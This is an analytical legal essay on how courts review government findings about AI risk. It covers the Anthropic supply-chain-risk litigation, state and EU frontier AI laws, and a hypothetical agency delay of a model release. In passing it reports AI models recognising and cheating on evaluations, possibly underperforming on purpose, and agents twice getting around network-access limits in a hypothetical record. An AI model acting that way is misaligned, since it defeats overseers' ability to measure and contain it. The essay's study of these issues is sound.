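The closest real case is a dispute over Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

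On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on March 3. The Pentagon relied on two statutes that define "supply chain risk" similarly.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
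| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which court | Federal trial court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

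Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo written on the first working day after Hegseth announced its conclusion.

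The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But no one disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers then emphasized instead the danger that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon tests new versions before using them.

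The government asked for the deference to expert predictions that Justice O'Connor had described in *Baltimore Gas*. Lin replied that even with maximum deference, she could not uphold a prediction of sabotage that had no articulable basis. Under *State Farm*, she found the Pentagon's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence, and faulted the Pentagon for apparently never considering milder measures. She also thought the reasons were a pretext. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

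Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She rejected the government's request to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon reconsidered it. An earlier injunction had blocked the designation for more than five months, and the government had not shown that this caused any harm.

The second case went directly to the appeals court. The 2018 law behind section 4713 lets that court overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, exceeds the statute, or lacks substantial support in the record. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the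 contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. It rejected the due process claim because Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Henderson dissented.

The two courts gave some of the same events different weight. Lin noted that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that the company's chief executive had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. At oral argument, Katsas suggested that the Pentagon's concern remained even without a remote kill switch, because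 "[t]he model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Unpredictability is a problem for a military customer, but other companies' models are unpredictable too.

The wording explains part of the split. "Any person" does not require an adversary, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". It is less clear whether "manipulate" covers restrictions that a supplier openly discloses. Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Thayer (2026), by contrast, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

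On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the agencies that carried out the President's wider ban cannot enforce it.

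### A risky supplier is not a catastrophic risk

The Pentagon found that Anthropic might be an unreliable supplier for the military, not that Claude could cause a catastrophe. In fact, the Pentagon was objecting to restrictions that Anthropic defended partly on safety grounds. The February announcements went further than this finding. President Trump's order covered every federal agency, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. An injunction blocked both measures. Neither would have stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to the general public, whereas a finding of catastrophic risk would concern the public and could take a model off the market altogether.

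The supply chain statutes would also be hard to apply to a dangerous model. They concern what an adversary or a "person" may do to a system, so they would not easily cover a model that caused a disaster through its own unexpected behavior, without any tampering.

The litigation is still evidence of how judges treat claims about AI when the government invokes national security. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion and was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. A civilian agency regulating a commercial product could not count on courts to show the same restraint.

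### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

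SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require any official to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A court could still have to judge the risk under SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and the attorney general sues because the company's own tests suggested otherwise. There would be no agency risk finding to defer to, so the court would hear evidence and decide for itself whether the statement was misleading.

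In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than California's SB 53. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model in specified ways. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban and made the act similar to SB 53, including in its definition of catastrophic risk. A new state office will oversee developers' disclosures from 2027, but New York officials will not have to find that a model is dangerous either.

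If either state later gave an official that power, *Loper Bright* would not control the review. The decision interprets the federal APA, which does not govern state agencies, and state courts have final authority over state law. California judges interpret statutes independently, but the weight they give an agency's view depends on the context. New York courts defer more readily when applying a statute takes specialized knowledge, but not when the question is only what the words mean. A New York court might therefore defer to an agency on whether a risk is "material", while a federal agency would have to show that Congress had delegated that question to it to get the same deference.

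Congress could override these state laws. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft described by Stan would also override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the laws remain valid until Congress acts or a court rules against them.

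### The European Commission and the precautionary principle

The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating a binding finding of catastrophic AI risk. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

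If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Judges would probably treat such a request as a decision the developer can challenge. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

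The leading EU case on uncertain risks is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU banned this use because bacteria might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines less effective. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the Danish evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health.

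The court, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the precautionary principle allows EU institutions to act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. They cannot act on "mere conjecture", and need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject their expert committee's opinion only for reasons at least as scientifically sound as the opinion. How much risk society should accept is a political decision, and judges intervene only if the institutions make a manifest error, misuse their powers or clearly exceed their discretion. The measure must also be proportionate.

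This is close to Judge Wright's approach in *Ethyl*, except that Wright had to find the authority for precaution in one word of one statute. EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of law, so a developer could not easily use Judge Ginsburg's argument from the right whale case that a legislature will say explicitly when it wants a precautionary approach.

Suppose the Commission orders a model withdrawn because tests suggest it could help a novice make a pathogen, but the AI Act's panel of independent scientists finds the tests unconvincing. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could still win in court, but it would have to answer the panel's criticisms at the same scientific level and explain why a milder measure, such as limiting who can use the model, would not be enough.

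EU courts can be strict about technical errors. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2025. EU experts had relied on a rat study in which the particles formed clumps, which are less dense than individual particles, but they used the density of individual particles. They therefore underestimated how much of the rats' lungs the powder filled, which mattered because lungs overloaded with any dust can develop tumors. An AI developer that found a comparable mistake in the Commission's tests could win without persuading the court that its model was safe.

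## How a court would review a finding of catastrophic AI risk

No US court has yet reviewed an agency's finding that an AI model could kill large numbers of people. A hypothetical case shows how existing law would apply to such a finding.

Suppose Congress lets an agency delay the release of a "frontier AI model" that "may present a substantial danger to public health or safety". The agency must publish a proposed finding, take comments for 30 days and explain its final decision, which the developer can challenge in the D.C. Circuit under the usual APA tests. A company is about to release a new model. The agency concludes that the model could help a small group make and spread a deadly virus, and it delays the release for six months. The administrative record contains four kinds of evidence:

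| Evidence | Content | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | 14 of 20 novices using the model wrote a workable plan for growing a harmless stand-in virus, compared with 4 of 20 using only a search engine | A plan is not a weapon |
| Safety incidents | Agents running on the company's previous model twice got around limits on their network access | Neither incident involved biology |
| Developer's risk report | The company rates the risk of mass casualties as very low | The company blacked out much of its evidence |
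| Expert estimates | Seven experts put the chance that the release leads to an attack killing 10,000 people within two years at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent | No such attack has ever happened |

### What real evidence looks like

Evaluators have already produced most of these kinds of evidence. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging AI companies. METR thought this unlikely, but noted that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

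METR had closer access to Anthropic in 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work, about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

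METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An agency that saw only the public version would not have known how close to 2 Anthropic thought it was.

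After reading the private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a statute had attached a legal duty to that threshold, the disagreement over whether the models had crossed it could have ended up in court.

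Outside groups also review safety incidents. METR, for example, has investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### What "may present a substantial danger" means

In the hypothetical case, the court starts with the words of the statute and owes the agency no deference on their meaning. The developer might argue that "may" requires the danger to be probable. That argument should fail, because the D.C. Circuit read "may" to mean possibility in an almost identical phrase in the Superfund law.

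The developer has a better argument about "substantial danger". In the Superfund case, Judge Millett required a risk that is "both serious and real, not hypothesized", and nobody has carried out an attack like the one the agency fears. The agency would answer that a danger can be real before anyone has died from it. It would cite the experiment with novices as evidence, and *Ethyl* for the principle that a low probability can be enough if the harm would be very grave. But *Ethyl* interpreted "endanger", and Millett did not decide whether the same principle applies to "substantial danger".

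The developer could also argue that the danger comes from terrorists rather than the model. A court would probably reject this argument because it would exempt nearly all misuse from a law about dangerous AI.

The court would find it harder to decide what to compare the model with. The developer would argue that only the danger the model adds beyond search engines and rival models already on sale should count. The agency would respond with Judge Wright's point about lead, that a source can be dangerous in combination with others. If the court sided with the developer, the experiment would still help the agency because it measured what the model added to a search engine, though it did not compare the model with its rivals.

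Under *Chevron*, the agency would have won the disputes over minimum probability and over which products to compare if its reading was reasonable. Now it must persuade the court that its reading is the best one, or that Congress left the choice to the agency. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) point to two paragraphs of *Loper Bright* that leave more room for agency discretion than the rest of the opinion suggests. Stephenson (2026) notes that the Court acknowledged that vague or open-ended language is sometimes an implicit delegation. "Substantial" is a good candidate for such a delegation. The case for delegation is weaker on which products to compare, because that question concerns the kind of danger that counts rather than the amount.

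The developer would probably also argue that delaying the release violates its freedom of speech. Courts decide constitutional questions for themselves, as they did under *Chevron*. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, and think courts would probably allow a licensing scheme with proper safeguards. If a court treated the rule as a restriction on what a model may output about biology, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof that they were about to attack. They think that reasoning applies better to biological weapons than to the danger of losing control of an AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

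### Applying the words to the evidence

Even if both sides accept that probability and severity should be considered together, they may still disagree about whether the expected toll is substantial. For a harm of 10,000 deaths, the experts' estimates of 0.1 to 10 percent imply an expected toll of 10 to 1,000 deaths, and the middle estimate of 1 percent implies 100.

The developer would argue that this is a question about what the word means, which judges must decide. The agency would argue that it is applying the law to the facts, or making a policy judgment that Congress left to it. It could cite *Urias-Orellana*, where the Supreme Court deferred on whether agreed facts amounted to persecution, but that ruling relied on a clause in immigration law that the invented statute lacks.

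*Characterizing Agency Determinations After Loper Bright* calls the choice between these labels the "characterization step" and argues that courts have paid it little attention. The choice mattered less when agencies got deference under either label, but now it can decide the case. The end of *Chevron* would affect the invented agency most at this step.

As in the solvent example, the agency would have a better chance of being upheld if it explained why this model's test results, intended users and safeguards make the danger substantial, rather than announcing a general definition.

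### The tests and the forecasts

From this point the review would be much the same as under *Chevron*, because the disputes are about evidence and reasoning.

An experiment with forty people is small, and a skeptical judge might react to it as the Fifth Circuit did to the 240 rats in the formaldehyde case. But if the AI model made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 14 to 4 in fewer than one experiment in 200. The developer's stronger objection is that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, grow a real virus and spread it, which the experiment didn't test. The agency can't ethically test those steps on the public, but it needs some evidence for each of them, perhaps from laboratory work with harmless organisms or from specialists who explain which steps the AI model makes easier. Without that evidence, the agency would be in much the same position as EPA was when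 it applied a model of gases to a solid.

If a model can recognize a test, the result may be wrong in either direction. The model might hide an ability, which would understate the danger, or cheat, which would make it look more capable than it is. When METR tested GPT-5, it addressed both problems by having an AI review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

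The agency must not use this uncertainty selectively. If it treats a bad test result as proof of danger and a good one as a sign of concealment by the model, no developer could pass, and a court should find that arbitrary. The agency would be in a stronger position if it had announced in advance which results would count as reassuring and how it would check for concealment.

The agency might also use a forecast to argue that the danger is growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "time horizon" of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

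A developer would have plenty of published criticism to submit:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
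- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with what companies see in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.
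- Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

These criticisms matter less if the agency uses the forecast only to show that models are improving quickly. The doubling time is the most robust part of METR's analysis, and the D.C. Circuit requires only a rational relationship between a model and what it represents. But the forecast is poor evidence about viruses, because most of METR's tasks involve software. If the agency relied on it to show that a written plan could become a working weapon, the court should reject that use.

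The developer's control of the evidence also makes public comment harder. In the forever chemicals case, the D.C. Circuit repeated that an agency must let the public comment on the "critical information" behind a rule. The developer could hardly object that it lacked access to its own data, but it could object if the agency relied on secret tests of a rival's model. Outside scientists who want to comment would have to work from a redacted version of the evidence. An agency can reduce the problem by publishing a summary of what it relied on and giving the court the full text under seal.

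If the developer withholds data that might show the model is safe, the agency should ask for it in writing. In *Prometheus*, the Supreme Court accepted a prediction based on poor data partly because the agency had asked for better evidence and received little. A refusal doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, and it would count against the developer only if Congress put the burden of proof on developers, as it did with pesticide makers.

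*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes "deference to audit" for agencies that use AI to make decisions. The court would check whether the agency had examined and documented its system, without deciding whether the system was right. A court could treat safety tests similarly, by asking who ran them and whether an outside reviewer had seen the unredacted results. Judges could check these things without repeating the tests, though a carefully audited test can still measure the wrong thing.

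The agency must also address obvious alternatives. The developer would ask why it couldn't release the model with a filter on biology questions, or only to customers who prove their identity. In the forever chemicals case, the D.C. Circuit excused EPA from considering a plan to supply bottled water to scores of communities for decades because it was plainly unworkable, but a filter is not plainly unworkable. The agency also couldn't ignore evidence that a rival would release an equally capable model in two months, since delaying the developer's release might then achieve very little.

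### A hundredfold disagreement

The median of the seven estimates is 1 percent, but their average is about 2.7 percent because the highest estimate pulls it up. The other six average about 1.5 percent. An agency that reports only the average of all seven would hide how much that figure depends on one expert.

Finding out why the experts disagree would be more useful. Suppose the experts at the two extremes both think there is a 20 percent chance that a capable group will try to use the model for an attack. One thinks such an attempt would succeed half the time, which makes the chance of a successful attack 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percent. The other thinks it would succeed 1 time in 200, which makes the chance 0.20 × 0.005, or 0.1 percent. They disagree only about how likely an attempt is to succeed, so the agency can concentrate its evidence and explanation on that question.

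The developer would argue that a hundredfold range in the experts' estimates means nobody knows the risk, and that the agency picked the answer it wanted. Courts have accepted wider gaps, such as the 3,000-fold one in *Huntsman*, but there EPA had data on thousands of workers and had tested its curve against that data. The experts here have no past attacks to test their estimates against, so the court can review only their reasoning.

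The agency's safest course is to show that its finding does not depend on which expert is right. If it can defend even a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths as a substantial danger, it need not choose among the experts. If it thinks the chance must be at least 1 percent to count as substantial, four of the seven experts support its finding, and it has to explain why it found them more convincing than the other three. It should not adopt the 10 percent figure merely because it is the most cautious. The National Marine Fisheries Service lost the right whale case after choosing pessimistic values for that reason, although its statute required a finding of what was "likely" and the statute here does not.

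Expert opinion about AI also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. That March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that the forecast already seemed much too low, because METR had put a new model at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though it came from a new and harder set of tasks. An agency that collects estimates in January and decides in June should ask its experts whether their estimates have changed.

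### Remedy and delay

More evidence can't repair a finding that rests on a misreading of the statute. But if the agency loses because it ignored the biology filter, it can consider the filter and try again. The court would then have to choose between vacating the delay and leaving it in force while the agency reconsiders.

Under the *Allied-Signal* test, which does not depend on *Chevron*, the developer would emphasize lost sales and the agency would emphasize the lives at risk. The agency's case would be strongest if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. If customers could reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer could still withdraw it.

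A six-month order would probably expire before the court ruled. Courts can still decide such a case if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for review. That could produce a useful precedent, but the developer would already have lost the six months. It would therefore ask the court to suspend the order at the start, when the judges had hardly begun to study the record. The ruling on that request might settle the dispute in practice.

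EPA designated the two forever chemicals in May 2024, 20 months after proposing to do so, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 27 months later, in August 2026. The chemicals did not change in that time, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double 7.5 times in 27 months, growing from 27 hours to about 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

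That is an extrapolation, and a time horizon doesn't measure danger. If the doubling time were up to 10 percent longer or shorter, the increase would be from about 110 to 320 times. Naam's comparison also suggests that progress on benchmarks overstates progress in real work. But even if the trend were much slower, the court would still be judging evidence about an obsolete model.

Courts can move faster. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic less than seven months after the formal determination. That is still long enough for almost two doublings, and it is longer than the delay in the hypothetical case.

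The agency may receive new test results after the comment period closes. Under the approach in the forever chemicals case, it could probably rerun the same experiment on an updated model without taking more comments, but switching to a different experiment might require another round. This is awkward because evaluators have to keep changing their tests as models get too good at the old ones.

### The same record under two other statutes

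If the statute instead required a "significant risk", as in the benzene case, the developer would point out that the danger to any one person is small. An expected toll of 100 among 340 million Americans is a risk of about 1 in 3.4 million. Even the highest estimate gives a risk of 1 in 340,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. The agency would reply that Congress was worried about 10,000 people dying at once, and that averaging the risk over the whole population obscures that danger.

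Both ways of measuring significance are reasonable, so under *Chevron* the agency could have chosen between them. Now the court would choose, unless it found that Congress had delegated the question to the agency. The agency would also need to show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. If it set the threshold for significance at a 0.5 percent chance of the attack, five of the seven experts would put the model at or above it. Their agreement would give the finding some support, but their reasons would matter more than their number.

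Relying on an old statute would be much riskier for the agency. Suppose Congress passes no AI law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tries to delay the model under its power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", wording that dates from 1938. The Commission could use that power against a company that lied about its model's safety. To block an honest company's release, it would have to call the release unfair. Since 1994, a practice has counted as unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". If "likely" means more likely than not, as it did in the right whale case, a 10 percent chance of such injury wouldn't be enough.

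The major questions doctrine would be another obstacle. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing scheme for AI would trigger it, and note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act could support such a scheme, because that law is mainly about securing supplies for national defense. *Chevron* deference might have helped the agency defend its reading of the word "unfair", but the agency would probably still have lost, because in 2022 the Supreme Court had already required agencies to show clear authority for major decisions.

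### Does *Loper Bright* cripple technical AI regulation?

Several commentators predicted in 2024 that the end of *Chevron* would affect AI especially strongly. The law firm Venable, in *Supreme Court's Chevron Decision and Its Implications for AI Regulation*, expected an "outsized impact". Quinn (2024), in *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*, argued that agencies would have to justify every regulation with technical arguments that persuade judges who don't know the field. Quinn's examples include a judge deciding whether there is a compelling case for the extra compounds in a drug.

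Quinn's worry overstates what changed, because courts still review an agency's facts and policy choices deferentially. In the hypothetical case, the judges would decide for themselves what kind of danger the law covers, but they would defer to the agency on whether the experiment was good science. The worry is more convincing where the legal and scientific questions overlap, as when a judge has to say what makes a model "frontier".

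Bullock (2024) gave a more careful warning in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, shortly before the Court ruled. The usual arguments for deference, that agencies know more than judges and act faster than Congress, are especially strong for a technology that keeps surprising its makers. Bullock also predicted trouble for agencies that apply old statutes to AI, because those statutes have many gaps that *Chevron* let agencies fill. The FTC example supports this prediction, though the major questions doctrine accounts for much of the agency's difficulty.

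Others expected less to change. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, pointed out that *Chevron* applied only to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* added that overruling *Chevron* has little bearing on state AI laws. *Characterizing Agency Determinations* disputes that *Chevron* played a significant role in how courts reviewed agencies. The early results don't settle the argument. A Center for Progressive Reform study (2026) of the first 14 months after *Chevron* was overruled found that lower courts were still struggling with the new framework.

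The main reply to the pessimists is that Congress can solve much of the problem by writing clearer laws. Bullock suggests giving an agency express discretion to define "frontier model". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes statutory definitions from those an agency adopts by regulation. A fixed number in a statute is clear but may soon be out of date, while an agency can revise its own definition. Congress could also tell courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of particular terms, which would restore *Chevron* for a single law.

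This reply is sound but incomplete. Such a law would remove most of the difference that *Loper Bright* makes in the invented case, especially if Congress wrote "in the agency's judgment" before "may present a substantial danger", but Congress would have to pass it first. Quinn doubts that legislators know enough about AI to write precise rules. That is a good reason to delegate the details, but legislators would still need to decide which kinds of danger the agency may consider.

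A carefully drafted statute could help just as much with problems that *Loper Bright* didn't cause. Mark and Scher think slow agency procedure is the largest obstacle to licensing AI models. The statute could require developers to hand over unredacted test results, put the burden of proof on them once the agency has shown a credible danger, and set a deadline for the court's decision. The hypothetical agency would have needed all of these provisions under *Chevron* too.
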